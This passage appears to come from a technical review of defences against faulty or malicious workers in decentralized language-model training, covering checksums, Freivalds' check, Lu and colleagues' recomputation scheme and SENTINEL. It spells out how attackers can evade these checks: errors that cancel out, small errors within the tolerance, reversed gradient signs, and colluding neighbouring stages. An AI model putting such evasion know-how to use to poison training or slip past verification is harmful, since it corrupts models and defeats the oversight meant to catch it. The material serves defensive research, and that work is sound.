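In the four-worker example, let $x = 1$, so the weights are 5 and −2, and the fourth worker holds 5 + 2 × (−2) = 1. Suppose the gradients for the first two weights are 2 and 3, which gives the fourth worker a gradient of 2 + 2 × 3 = 8. With SGD and a step size of 0.1, the three weights become 4.8, −2.3 and 0.2, and the fourth worker's weight still matches the other two because 4.8 − 2 × 2.3 = 0.2. Adam's first step moves every weight by about the step size, whatever its gradient, so the weights become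 4.9, −2.1 and 0.9. The fourth worker should now hold 4.9 − 2 × 2.1 = 0.7, so the next check will fail even though every worker is honest.

The workers could encode the weights again after every update. Dutta and colleagues designed their method to avoid this, because encoding a matrix takes about as much arithmetic as multiplying a single example by it. Encoding adds relatively less work for language models, which use each weight for many tokens before changing it. One step in the larger runs of Ma and colleagues covered about a million tokens. But the parity workers would still have to receive new combinations of all the slices at every step.

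Re-encoding also weakens the protection. If a worker falsifies its update and the group then computes new parity weights from the false slice, the parity weights will match that slice. The group can still catch a false multiplication, but it no longer has an independent record that would reveal the false update.

### Checksums on faulty servers

A checksum uses the same linearity within a single multiplication. Huang and Abraham introduced the method in 1984 as algorithm-based fault tolerance. If $C = AB$ and $e$ is a vector of ones, then $Ce$, the sums of the rows of $C$, should equal $A(Be)$. Computing both requires only matrix-vector products, so for square matrices of width 4,096, the extra arithmetic is less than 0.1% of the multiplication.

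The chip can compute the checksum as needed, so the method also works when both matrices are new. *FT-Transformer* (2025) applies it to attention using two sets of multipliers, 1, 1, 1, … and 1, 2, 3, …, the same pair used to locate worker 2 above. It also limits the values that activations can take.

Ma and colleagues tested checksums on their 15 faulty servers. They added a check to every linear layer in the forward and backward passes and reported an error whenever

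$$\lVert Ce - A(Be) \rVert_\infty > ku\,\lVert A \rVert_\infty \lVert B \rVert_\infty .$$

The right side is a tolerance for rounding, where $k$ is the number of products summed in each entry of $C$ and $u$ is the relative rounding error of the number format. On the left, $\lVert\cdot\rVert_\infty$ means the largest entry in absolute value. For a matrix, it normally means the largest row sum of absolute values.

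The check raised frequent alarms on Node 14 but few or none on the other 14 servers. Ma and colleagues concluded that it couldn't both find most silent corruption and avoid false alarms. They suggest that the errors may have been too small to exceed the check's tolerance, that the extra work may have reduced the load on the chips and so suppressed some faults, or that the faults may have occurred outside matrix multiplication.

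They support the first reason with a calculation based on the errors they measured on Node 10. They estimate that even if all the wrong elements fell in one row, the row's total would change by a factor of only about 5, which would probably be within the tolerance.

The tolerance is very loose. For two square matrices of width 4,096 with random entries between −1 and 1, the right side of the test is about 2,050 in float32, the 32-bit format that Ma and colleagues used. A typical entry of the product is about 21, so an isolated error would have to be almost 100 times that size to trigger an alarm.

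Ma and colleagues chose float32 because the mathematics behind the tolerance requires $ku$ to be at most 0.01. At width 4,096, $ku$ is about 0.0005 in float32 but about 32 in bfloat16, the 16-bit format they had used for their other pretraining experiments. When they tried the check in bfloat16, it raised false alarms on healthy servers. The change of format makes the misses harder to interpret, because the errors they had measured in bfloat16 didn't necessarily match the alarms in float32. Node 14 had shown very few errors in the lock-step experiment.

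### A tolerance set by measurement

In *Calibrating the Checksum*, Khosla (2026) replaced the theoretical tolerance with a measured one. He ran 20,000 error-free multiplications in bfloat16 on one Tesla T4 GPU, recorded how far the two sides of the check differed in each row, and extrapolated to a threshold that should cause one false alarm per million multiplications. He then flipped individual bits in the results of other multiplications to see which errors the check would catch.

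| Bits flipped | Effect on the number | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| One exponent bit | Multiplies or divides it by a power of two | 304 of 400 |
| The sign bit | Reverses its sign | 156 of 200 |
| One of the four higher fraction bits | Changes it by about 3% to 49% | 10 of 200 |
| One, two or four of the three lowest fraction bits in the matrix's entries | Changes each affected entry by about 0.4% to 3% | 0 of 600 |

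Khosla had set a target of 90% for exponent bits before collecting any data, and the check reached 76%. Comparing the rows separately was essential, because an earlier version that added all the rows into a single number caught none of 1,800 sign and fraction flips.

His matrices also had random entries between −1 and 1 and a width of 4,096, so the thresholds can be compared. An isolated error of about 13, rather than about 2,050, triggers his alarm, but 13 is still more than half the size of a typical entry in the product. Lowering the threshold further would make healthy chips trigger the alarm too often.

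The results come from a single GPU, with errors inserted after the multiplication finished, so they don't indicate how many real faults the check would catch. Khosla recommends the check as a low-overhead first filter. Integer arithmetic has no rounding, so the two sides match exactly, but Ma and colleagues trained in floating-point formats, as large runs generally do.

An attacker can exploit the tolerance, because small errors in the same direction can pass every check and still build up over many steps.

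### Errors that cancel out

An attacker who knows the multipliers can also hide errors of any size. Suppose a worker should return 5, −2 and 4. The plain total is 7, and the total with multipliers 1, 2 and 3 is 5 − 4 + 12 = 13. If the worker returns 6, −4 and 5 instead, both totals are unchanged, so the false answer passes both checks. The changes here are 1, −2 and 1, and the totals would still be 7 and 13 if each change were a million times larger.

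Freivalds' check prevents this by choosing the multipliers at random after the worker has committed to its answer. The checker draws a random vector $r$ of zeros and ones and compares $Cr$ with $A(Br)$. If $C$ is wrong, at least one row of the error $C - AB$ has a nonzero entry. Whatever the other multipliers are, at most one of the two possible values for that entry's multiplier makes the row's total error zero, so a wrong answer passes with probability at most one half. Twenty independent checks reduce this to less than one in a million.

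The false answer above has errors of 1, −2 and 1. They cancel for only two of the eight possible vectors, all zeros and all ones, so one random check catches it three times out of four.

A chip can't be trusted to run this check on itself, so another worker has to do it. That worker can choose $r$ in secret and store the single row $r^{\top}W$ instead of the whole slice $W$. When the chip reports $y$ as its answer to $Wx$, the checker compares $r^{\top}y$ with $(r^{\top}W)x$. This takes far less memory than a duplicate, but the chip has to send its answer to the checker before the all-reduce combines it with the other chips' answers. The checker must also update its stored row whenever the weights change. With SGD it can do this from $\delta$ and $x$, but with Adam it would need the new weights from the chip it is checking.

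Random multipliers prevent deliberate cancellation, but floating-point checks still need a tolerance, so small errors can pass. The checks also don't verify the input. If an earlier pipeline stage sends a false activation, every worker in the next group can multiply it correctly, and all the parity equations and checksums will hold.

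## Recomputing the previous stage: the proposal of Lu and colleagues

Codes and checksums inside a stage can't verify the activation that the stage receives. Lu, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models*, proposed that each stage repeat the previous stage's work and compare the results. They released the preprint in December 2023 and published a revised version at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024, as a position paper meant to draw attention to the problem. Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, credit them with the first attack on pipeline parallelism.

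Earlier work on keeping pipelines running had considered only machine failures. Most defences against malicious participants came from federated learning, in which each participant trains a full copy of the model on its own data and sends its updates to a server. Lu and colleagues gave two reasons why those defences would not work for pipelines.

One problem is the "lack of comparable values". A federated server can look for outliers among many versions of the same update, whereas a stage in a single pipeline receives one message from one neighbour. The argument is weaker for a run with many replicas, such as Llama 3's short-text layout, but Lu and colleagues had in mind people who pool scattered machines and can mostly run only one pipeline.

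The other reason is that each stage depends on its predecessor. A federated server can discard a suspicious update and continue with the rest, but a pipeline stage has no other input, so it must use what it receives or stop the run. A pipeline also has far more messages to check. A federated server combines updates once per iteration, while in a six-stage pipeline each piece of a batch requires five transfers between machines in the forward pass and five in the backward pass. A dishonest stage can falsify any message it sends.

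### Flipped signs and random noise

Lu and colleagues assume that the first and last stages are trusted and that any other stage may be malicious. The attacker knows almost everything about the training setup but controls only one stage at a time.

The experiments used two crude attacks. In the forward attack, the malicious stage reverses the sign of every number in its activation. In the backward attack, it replaces the activation gradient with random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. These numbers are probably much larger than those in the true gradient, since Dolatabadi and colleagues report that activation gradients are orders of magnitude smaller than activations.

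Lu and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained language models on Wikipedia articles, abstracts of scientific papers and web pages from the OpenWebText collection, with each model split over six machines. The attack rate is the share of iterations in which the attacker interferes. They measured model quality by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 41 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among 41 equally likely tokens.

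| Model and text | No attack | Forward, 0.3 | Forward, 0.7 | Backward, 0.3 | Backward, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M, Wikipedia | 29.8 | 24.8 | 52.4 | 27.7 | 2,128 |
| OPT-350M, abstracts | 22.6 | 20.9 | 1,384 | 56.1 | 1,384 |
| OPT-350M, web pages | 41.4 | 38.3 | 3,578 | 355 | 3,584 |
| GPT2-1.5B, Wikipedia | 40.1 | 56.4 | 2,504 | 25.5 | 788 |
| GPT2-1.5B, abstracts | 35.3 | 28.9 | 843 | 23.4 | 275 |
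| GPT2-1.5B, web pages | 53.4 | 989 | 3,226 | 105 | 2,065 |

At a rate of 0.7, every attack made the model worse. One raised perplexity by only 76%, and the others multiplied it by between 8 and 87. (The conference version mentions increases of more than 200 times, but its table contains none.)

At a rate of 0.3, seven of the twelve attacked models ended with a lower perplexity than the model trained without an attack. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the clean models training for so long that they overfitted their training text, a process the attacks interrupted. They report in the preprint, but not in the conference version, that they switched off dropout in all the runs because random dropping would have made the defence's copied layers disagree with the originals. Dropout is a standard protection against overfitting. The explanation is plausible but untested. Neither version gives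 the models' perplexity before fine-tuning, which would show whether clean training had made them worse.

Ersoy and colleagues point out that an attack like this is easy to notice because performance falls and the loss rises. That is true of nearly all the runs at 0.7, but the final perplexity of the seven improved models would not have made anyone suspect an attack.

### The two checks

In the defence, stage $i$ holds its own layers, $M_i$, and a copy of the previous stage's layers, $M'_{i-1}$. It sends the activation $a_i$ to the next stage. The forward pass works as follows.

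1. Stage $i-1$ sends stage $i$ its output $a_{i-1}$, along with the input $b_{i-1}$ that it claims to have used.
2. Stage $i$ runs the copied layers on that input and checks that $M'_{i-1}(b_{i-1}) = a_{i-1}$.
3. Stage $i-2$ sends its own output directly to stage $i$, over what Lu and colleagues call a jumping connection. Stage $i$ checks that $b_{i-1} = a_{i-2}$.
4. If either check fails, stage $i$ alerts the person running the training. Otherwise it computes its own output.

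Suppose stage 1 sends 2 and stage 2 multiplies by 3, so stage 2 should send 6. If stage 2 reports an input of 2 and an output of −6, stage 3 recomputes 6 and finds the error. An attacker controlling stage 2 could avoid this mismatch by reporting an input of −2, for which −6 is the correct output. But stage 3 has also received the 2 directly from stage 1, so it can detect the false input.

### Skipping the suspects

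An alert from stage 4 doesn't show which stage is at fault. Stage 3 may have sent false values, stage 2 may have sent different activations to stages 3 and 4, or stage 4 may have raised a false alarm. Lu and colleagues rule out stage 2 by routing every activation through a trusted central server, which gives both recipients the same copy, so the fault must lie with stage 3 or stage 4.

Restarting the iteration would waste the work already done, so the server sends stage 2's output straight to stage 5 and skips both suspect stages. The idea comes from stochastic depth, a training method that leaves out randomly chosen layers. Skipping stages can work in a transformer because each layer adds a correction to its input, and later layers can often work without a few of these corrections.

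Stages 3 and 4 can't update their parameters in a skipped step. Stage 2 must also leave its parameters unchanged, because otherwise the copy of its layers on stage 3 would be out of date. In a six-stage pipeline, half the stages therefore miss that step's update.

A malicious stage could exploit this without falsifying any activation. If it raised a false alarm at every step, it would keep its honest predecessor out of training indefinitely. Lu and colleagues don't describe how to decide which of the two suspects to expel. Separating them by moving one to another position would make the next alarm more informative.

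### Better than no attack

Lu and colleagues tested the defence on four models under the forward attack, at a rate of 0.5.

| Model | Abstracts: clean | Attacked | Defended | Web pages: clean | Attacked | Defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M | 22.6 | 602 | 19.3 | 41.4 | 3,564 | 34.9 |
| Bloom-560M | 67.2 | 1,683 | 22.5 | 122 | 3,985 | 61.7 |
| GPT2-1.5B | 35.3 | 185 | 19.1 | 53.4 | 2,435 | 36.6 |
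| Bloom-7B | 59.1 | 818 | 27.9 | 103 | 3,077 | 52.6 |

The defence reduced the attacked models' perplexity by factors of 10 to 102. All eight defended models also did better than the models trained with no attack, which detection alone can't explain. Lu and colleagues suggest that skipping stages limited overfitting, much as dropout would have. If so, a fairer comparison would be with a clean run that skipped stages at random or used dropout. Dropout could also have been used with the copied layers, because a stage and its copy could drop the same entries by sharing a random seed, as chips do in Megatron-LM.

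At most of the steps measured, the defended runs also had a lower training loss than runs that restarted after each attack. Some advantage is expected, because a skipped step still trains half the stages, whereas a restart discards the attacked step. The comparison counts training steps, so it doesn't show which method finishes sooner.

### Rounding on different chips

Lu and colleagues describe their method as a "100% detection strategy". They derived the figure from the logic of the two checks and did not measure the detection rate. The logic holds for a single liar with an honest successor, as long as an honest recomputation gives exactly the same numbers.

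On mixed hardware, a recomputed result often doesn't match the original exactly. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained identical models on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same data order, random seed, software version and deterministic settings. The results still differed because the GPUs added numbers in different orders. To get exact agreement, they had to compute in 64-bit precision and round intermediate results to 32 bits. They also had to record which way one GPU rounded borderline values so that the other could round them the same way. Their largest model had 117 million parameters.

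Lu and colleagues used six machines with a mixture of A40, V100, RTX 3090 and Quadro RTX 5000 GPUs, and neither version of the paper explains how a stage distinguishes a rounding difference from a deliberately false result. Requiring exact equality would probably cause false alarms. A tolerance would prevent them but, as with checksums, would let small errors through. The experiments don't test this problem because they used reversed signs, which any sensible tolerance would expose.

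### Two neighbours who collude

The guarantee also fails if two neighbouring stages collude. Suppose stage 3 sends −6 when it should send 6. Stage 4 recomputes stage 3's output and finds the error, but does not report it and computes its own output correctly from −6. Stage 5's checks both pass, because stage 4's reported input matches what stage 3 sent and stage 4's output is correct for that input. The central server does not catch the error either, because it forwards activations without recomputing them.

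If two attackers are placed at random among $m$ unprotected stages, the probability that they are adjacent is $2/m$. This is 1/2 for a six-stage pipeline, which has four unprotected stages, and 1/7 for a 16-stage pipeline. Attackers who can choose their positions will choose adjacent stages.

Two neighbouring stages could defeat this design by colluding, a weakness similar to one in the system that inspired it, *Bamboo* (Thorpe, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). Bamboo trains models on cheap cloud machines that the provider can withdraw at any time. Each machine holds a copy of the next machine's layers and takes over if that machine disappears, but this fails if two consecutive machines disappear together. Thorpe and colleagues reduce the risk by placing neighbours in different data-centre zones, which rarely lose machines at the same time. Giving neighbouring stages to different owners would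 similarly reduce the risk of collusion, but in an open network one person may be able to join under several names. A further copy two stages along would expose a colluding pair, but not three colluders in a row.

### How the copies stay identical

Training changes the parameters at every step, so the checks work only if each copy changes in the same way as its original. Lu and colleagues state that the two remain identical but don't explain how. The two obvious ways to keep them identical offer very different protection.

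The previous stage could send its new parameters after every update, but the copy would then inherit any false update. In the earlier two-stage example, a stage that should have moved its weight from 2 to 1.7 set it to 1 instead. The copy would also hold 1, so every later recomputation would agree with the false weight.

Alternatively, stage $i$ could update the copy itself. It has the input to the copied layers, which arrived over the jumping connection. It also has the activation gradient for their output, because it computes that gradient to send back to stage $i-1$. So it could run the backward pass through the copied layers and get their weight gradient without relying on stage $i-1$. The copy would hold 1.7 while the original held 1, and the next forward check would reveal the difference.

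Used this way, the copy supplies the second gradient that a divided model lacks. Both workers compute the gradient for the same parameters from the same data, so their results should be equal if both are honest. As in the voting schemes for data parallelism, a mismatch reveals an error, but correcting it would take a third computation to provide a majority, so an alert doesn't identify which of the two workers is at fault.

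Updating the copy independently would also make it possible to check the backward pass. Lu and colleagues describe that check only as the forward check in reverse. A literal reversal doesn't work, because checking an activation gradient requires the layers of the next stage, but each stage has a copy of the previous one. However, when stage $i$ runs the backward pass through its copy, it also obtains the activation gradient that stage $i-1$ should send to stage $i-2$. The central server could compare this gradient with the one stage $i-1$ computes.

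However, rounding differences would accumulate in the parameters, so copies on different types of chip would slowly drift apart. Occasionally copying the parameters across would correct the drift but also carry over any false updates.

### Memory and computation

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the copies take extra GPU memory and slow training, but they don't measure how much. Every stage except the first also stores the previous stage's layers, so a six-stage pipeline holds 11 sets of layers instead of six. A copy that updates itself also needs its own optimiser data. At 16 bytes per parameter, as in the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model, one sixth of a seven-billion-parameter model takes about 19 gigabytes. Each stage after the first would need another 19 gigabytes for its copy of the previous stage's layers.

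A backward pass takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass. Repeating only the forward pass therefore adds at most a third to the computation, and repeating both nearly doubles it. Dolatabadi and colleagues later estimated that the recomputation halves the network's throughput, based on a conceptual comparison rather than a measured run.

Bamboo hides much of this overhead. Its machines do as much of the extra forward work as they can when they would otherwise be idle, and do the extra backward work only after a neighbour disappears. Most of the extra memory goes to intermediate results, not the copied layers, so Thorpe and colleagues move those results to CPU memory until a machine needs them.

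A defence against false results has less room for such savings. A false gradient isn't obvious the way a missing machine is, so the backward check would have to run at every step. In Lu and colleagues' design, a stage also finishes checking its predecessor before it starts its own work, which can nearly double the time a piece of a batch takes to move forward through the pipeline.

The extra copies also create a privacy risk. Lu and colleagues warn that a curious operator may be able to reconstruct training data from the values its stage receives, and their defence gives each stage the activations of two earlier stages as well as the parameters of its neighbour.

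## Comparing a stage with its own recent average: SENTINEL

In March 2026, Dolatabadi and colleagues at Pluralis Research, a company that trains language models on machines pooled over the internet, published a defence called SENTINEL. It compares each worker's output with the recent average output of all the workers at the same stage, so it needs neither copied layers nor repeated work. The comparison takes so little computation that a CPU can do it. But it can only show that an output is unusual, and a false output can look normal.

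### Eight workers with the same layers

SENTINEL works in runs that combine pipeline and data parallelism. The main experiments used 16 stages with eight workers each, 128 workers in all. The eight workers at a stage hold the same parameters and process different texts.

Dolatabadi and colleagues' statement that a pipeline allows no aggregation applies only between stages, since SENTINEL itself first averages the workers' activations within a stage.

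The pipeline can't use that average in place of an activation. If one worker has processed a recipe and seven others have processed court rulings, the next stage needs the recipe's own activation, not the median of all eight, to predict the recipe's next word. But the same parameters produced all eight activations, so they have similar statistical properties, such as the typical size and sign of each entry. The average can therefore show what a normal activation looks like.

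This comparison still needs an honest majority of workers at each stage, which SENTINEL assumes. It also needs several replicas. In a single pipeline, each stage's average would come from only one worker, so a malicious worker would be compared only with its own past outputs.

### Four distances and a threshold

A trusted machine called a verifier sits between each pair of stages, and every activation and activation gradient passes through it. For a stage with $d$ workers, the verifier keeps a moving average

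$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\frac{1}{d}\sum_{r=1}^{d} h_{t,r},$$

where $h_{t,r}$ is the activation from worker $r$ at step $t$. It keeps a second average of the activation gradients in the same way. In the main experiments $\beta$ is 0.9 for activations and 0.8 for gradients. If the noise is independent from step to step, the moving average of activations has only 1/19 of the variance of a single step's average.

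The verifier then measures how far each new output lies from the previous moving average, in four ways:

- *Mean absolute difference* is the average gap between matching entries.
- *Normalised Euclidean distance* is the average squared gap after rescaling both vectors to mean 0 and variance 1.
- *Sign flip ratio* is the share of entries with opposite signs.
- *Sliced Wasserstein distance* measures how differently the values are distributed, using projections onto random directions.

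Honest outputs vary too, so the verifier sets its thresholds from recent history. For each kind of distance, it takes the values from the last 100 steps and finds their quartiles $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$. It flags a worker whose distance $\Gamma$ satisfies

$$|\Gamma - q_2| \geq k\,(q_3 - q_1).$$

Suppose the quartiles are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and $k$ is 1.5, the conventional value. The verifier flags any distance of 0.7 or less, or of 1.3 or more, so an output can be too close to the average as well as too far from it. The verifier adjusts $k$ to keep false alarms near a chosen rate, and it also keeps the thresholds at least a minimum distance from the median. It raises an alarm if any one of the four measures crosses a threshold.

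### Tainted results and bans

A false activation from stage 5 also makes the outputs of honest workers at later stages look unusual. The verifier that flags it therefore signals the later verifiers to mark that batch's results as tainted. The later verifiers don't count tainted results against the workers that produced them or add those results to the moving averages.

In the backward pass, SENTINEL's verifiers send the affected workers the average activation gradient instead of the true one. The average comes from other texts, so it only roughly approximates the true gradient, but it lets the replica continue. Dolatabadi and colleagues saw no effect on training, which they attribute to the other replicas still supplying useful gradients. The workers can't tell from the traffic that a verifier has flagged one of them.

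A deviation more than 100 times the threshold brings an immediate ban. A smaller one adds a violation to the worker's record, and five violations bring a ban. One hundred clean steps in a row remove a violation.

If the verifier flags more than half the workers at a stage in one step, it treats this as a change in the data or the model and clears the taint marks. Coordinated attackers can exploit this rule. If three of eight workers are attackers and all three are flagged, two false alarms about honest workers are enough to clear the marks, and the attackers' values then enter the moving average.

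### Attacks on a small Llama model

Dolatabadi and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 for 5,000 steps on web text. In most experiments they simulated the workers on one to three servers with eight GPUs each. All workers behaved honestly for the first 1,000 steps. The first stage and the last two remained honest throughout, leaving 13 stages open to attack.

In the first set of tests, two of the eight workers at each open stage were malicious and used the same type of attack. The attackers started six at a time. Recall is the share of attackers that SENTINEL caught, and precision is the share of flagged workers that were attackers. The table gives results on the C4 web-text collection, where training with no attack ended at a loss of 3.82.

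| Attack | Recall | Loss with SENTINEL | Loss without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations replaced by zeros | 100% | 3.81 | 11.76 |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 3.84 | 7.68 |
| Noise added to activations | 92% | 3.83 | 3.89 |
| Noise added to activation gradients | 100% | 3.83 | 10.81 |
| Gradients replaced by noise with a similar mean and spread | 79% | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| All gradient signs reversed | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |
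| 1% of gradient signs reversed | 0% | 3.99 | 3.98 |

A model that guesses uniformly among about 128,000 tokens, roughly the size of Llama 3's vocabulary, has a loss of 11.76. SENTINEL stopped the attacks that did this kind of damage, usually within six or seven steps. That is close to the minimum, because SENTINEL acts only after a worker's fifth violation.

In a harder test, three of the eight workers (37.5%) at each open stage were malicious, and each of the three used a randomly chosen attack. The results below include the F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. The mixture-of-experts and four-billion-parameter runs used only attacks on activations.

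| Model and text | Workers | Precision | Recall | F1 | Final loss | Loss with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-0.6B, C4 | 128 | 83.7% | 92.3% | 87.8% | 3.831 | 3.821 |
| Llama-3-0.6B, FineWeb | 128 | 81.8% | 92.3% | 86.7% | 3.827 | 3.840 |
| Llama-3-0.6B, OpenWebText | 128 | 91.9% | 87.2% | 89.5% | 3.784 | 3.778 |
| Llama-4-0.4B, mixture of experts | 128 | 73.5% | 92.3% | 81.8% | 3.617 | 3.628 |
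| DeepSeek-V3-1B, mixture of experts | 90 | 94.6% | 97.2% | 95.9% | 3.421 | 3.393 |
| Llama-3-4B, FineWeb | 176 | 94.9% | 68.6% | 79.6% | 3.714 | 3.668 |

On C4, the percentages correspond to catching 36 of 39 attackers and banning seven honest workers. SENTINEL did worst on the largest model, where it missed almost a third of the attackers. That model's loss ended 0.046 above the clean run's, which raises perplexity by about 5%.

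No single distance measure was enough. On the mixed C4 attacks, mean absolute difference alone gave an F1 of 79% and a loss of 3.88, and each of the other three alone left the loss above 6.

The moving average also proved necessary. Setting $\beta$ to 0 makes the verifier compare outputs with the average from a single step. Recall stayed at 100%, but precision fell to 23% and the loss rose to 6.25. The verifier apparently flagged every worker at the open stages, because flagging all 104 when 24 are attackers gives a precision of 23.08%, which matches the reported figure.

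With the moving average, precision in the same table is 100%. Dolatabadi and colleagues describe the attack as delayed activations, but the precision for that attack in their main results is 88.9%, so the two rows may not use the same attack. Either way, the moving average makes a large difference. This supports treating the workers at a stage as samples from a common distribution, because the average over eight unrelated texts is too noisy a reference until it is smoothed over many steps.

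### Gradients with reversed signs

SENTINEL missed every attack on C4 that changed only the signs of activation gradients, probably because the entries of these gradients vary around zero. Their moving average is therefore close to zero and gives little information about the correct sign.

Suppose a worker's true activation gradient is (0.3, 0.2, −0.3, −0.2) and the moving average is (0.01, −0.01, 0.01, −0.01). The mean absolute difference between them is 0.25, and half the signs disagree. If the worker reverses every sign in its gradient, the gradient points in exactly the wrong direction, but all four tests give the same results. The mean absolute difference is still 0.25, half the signs still disagree, and the normalised Euclidean distance doesn't change. The distribution of values also stays the same, because the reversed gradient contains the same four numbers in another order.

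Activations are different because many of their entries have a stable average away from zero. If an entry is usually about 2, a value of −2 stands out. SENTINEL detected every worker that reversed the signs of its activations.

Reversing only 1% of the gradient signs did more damage than reversing all of them, and Dolatabadi and colleagues don't explain why. On OpenWebText, the 1% attack left the protected model with a loss of 3.99, compared with 3.77 for the clean run. The detection percentages imply that SENTINEL caught four of the 24 attackers and flagged 29 honest workers.

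### How much harm the missed attacks did

Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that attacks escape detection only when they do little harm. Across more than 75 tests, SENTINEL most reliably caught the attacks that caused the highest losses. Missing a reversed sign is much less serious than missing a worker that sends zeros.

But the missed attacks still did damage. Two clean runs on FineWeb, one with verifiers and one without, ended with losses 0.022 apart, which gives a rough idea of ordinary variation. On C4, reversing 1% of gradient signs raised the loss by 0.17, nearly eight times that gap, and perplexity by about 19%. Training the clean model for 30,000 steps instead of 5,000 lowered its loss by 0.47, so the increase from the attack was more than a third of the improvement from training six times as long.

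On the 1.2-billion-parameter model, SENTINEL also never caught workers that added random noise to activations or activation gradients. Noise in the activations barely raised the loss, from 3.723 to 3.738, but noise in the gradients raised it to 3.805, which increases perplexity by about 9%.

Against delayed activations on the same model, SENTINEL caught every attacker, but its precision was only 37.5%. Flagging every worker at the open stages would give the same precision and recall, because three of the eight workers at each stage were malicious. Dolatabadi and colleagues note that they tuned the settings less carefully for this model than for the smaller one. SENTINEL may therefore need calibration for each new model before its alarms reliably distinguish attackers from honest workers.

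These attacks all aim to spoil training, so the loss is a reasonable measure of their harm. It wouldn't be a reasonable measure for a backdoor, which leaves normal behaviour intact. Dolatabadi and colleagues say that SENTINEL doesn't address backdoors.

### An attacker who knows about the average

In one experiment, the attackers knew how the defence worked. Each malicious worker kept its own moving average with the verifier's value of $\beta$. It then sent a copy of that average from 22 steps earlier (11 for gradients), shifted towards a chosen target and disguised with a little noise. SENTINEL caught all of these attackers, and the final loss was normal.

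The shared average explains part of this. If a fraction $\gamma$ of workers each add an error of size at most $\varepsilon$, they can move the average by at most $\gamma\varepsilon$. Two workers out of eight can move it by at most a quarter of their error, so the average shifts much less than their own values do.

This attack was still crude, because an old average contains almost no information about the current text. Without verifiers, it raised the loss to 7.78, the same as sending random numbers. A more careful attacker would compute the correct activation and add the largest error that stayed within all four thresholds. The experiment doesn't test that, and the reversed gradients show that some large errors pass even without that care.

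SENTINEL is also less effective when attackers coordinate. It worked well when up to 60% of the attackers acted together, but above that level it flagged many more honest workers. In a longer test of 30,000 steps, half the workers at each open stage were malicious, but only one began attacking in each round. F1 stayed between 81% and 89%, but this is weak evidence of how SENTINEL would perform if half the workers at a stage attacked at once.

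### The convergence theorem

Dolatabadi and colleagues support their claim about harmless misses with a theorem. For SGD with momentum and a fixed detection threshold $\tau$, it gives the bound

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla L(\theta_t)\rVert^2 \;\leq\; \frac{L_0-L^*}{\alpha T} + \frac{C_2\zeta^2 + D\sigma^2}{\alpha}, \qquad \zeta = \frac{\gamma\, G\, \tau}{L_\Omega(1+\gamma)}.$$

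The left side is the average squared length of the gradient over $T$ steps. On the right, $L_0$ is the initial loss, $L^*$ is a lower bound on the loss, and $\sigma^2$ measures sampling noise. The constants $\alpha$, $C_2$ and $D$ depend on the optimiser's settings and the curvature of the loss. The attackers' effect appears in $\zeta$, the largest error they are supposed to be able to cause in a weight gradient. It grows with the malicious fraction $\gamma$, the threshold $\tau$ and the factor $G$ by which later stages can amplify an error. $L_\Omega$ limits how quickly the measured distance can change.

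The first term shrinks as training continues, but the second remains. By the theorem, training therefore approaches a region where gradients are small, and a stricter threshold makes that region smaller. Small gradients don't guarantee a good model, because the loss of a neural network can flatten out far above its lowest value.

The bound can also be very loose. If each stage can at most double an error, the error in a false activation from stage 3 of 16 could grow by a factor of up to $2^{13}$, or 8,192.

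A more serious problem is that the theorem requires undetected errors to be small, but the supporting lemma proves only the converse, that sufficiently small errors go undetected. Large errors can go undetected too. In the example, the reversed gradient does so because its distance from the average is unchanged. The theorem therefore holds for attackers whose errors are already small, but it doesn't show that SENTINEL forces them to be small. It also doesn't cover AdamW, a variant of Adam, or moving thresholds, both of which the experiments used.

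### An honest majority at every stage

Since SENTINEL needs an honest majority at each stage, Dolatabadi and colleagues calculate how many malicious workers a run can contain if it assigns workers to stages at random. With $p$ stages of $d$ workers, every stage has fewer than $d/2$ malicious workers with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ if their total number $b$ satisfies

$$b \;\leq\; \frac{dp}{2} - p\sqrt{\frac{d}{2}\ln\frac{p}{\varepsilon}}.$$

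The first term is half of all the workers. The second is a safety margin, since random assignment can put too many malicious workers in one stage even when most workers are honest. The proof treats each worker as malicious with probability $b/(dp)$, uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the chance of a malicious majority at one stage, and adds these bounds over all $p$ stages.

For the main experiments, $d$ is 8 and $p$ is 16, so the limit is

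$$64 - 32\sqrt{\ln(16/\varepsilon)}.$$

This is positive only if $\ln(16/\varepsilon)$ is less than 4, that is, if $\varepsilon$ is above about 0.29. The lemma therefore guarantees nothing for this grid unless we accept a 29% risk of failure. An exact calculation with the same random model allows some malicious workers, but only seven out of 128 at a 1% risk.

The experiments avoided this problem by placing two or three malicious workers at each open stage. If each of the 128 workers had a 25% chance of being malicious, at least one of the 16 stages would lack an honest majority about 86% of the time. At 37.5%, this would be almost certain.

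More replicas raise the limit considerably. With 128 workers at each of 16 stages and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the limit is $1{,}024 - 348 = 676$ out of 2,048 workers, or 33%. Llama 3's short-text layout has the same numbers of replicas and stages, and there about 4% of servers, placed at random, could spoil half the replicas for a rule that compares weight gradients. If verifiers stop an error at the stage where it starts, the majority has to hold only within each stage, so bad workers at different stages no longer count toward one total of spoiled replicas. This advantage depends on the verifiers catching the errors.

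SENTINEL doesn't check weight gradients, so Dolatabadi and colleagues combined it with Krum and with Bulyan, a stricter rule built on Krum, and obtained F1 scores of 87% and 83%, respectively. The test shows that the methods can run together, but not that they stop both kinds of attack, because the attackers falsified only messages between stages. Krum also has no guarantee with three attackers among eight workers.

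### A test on 128 rented machines

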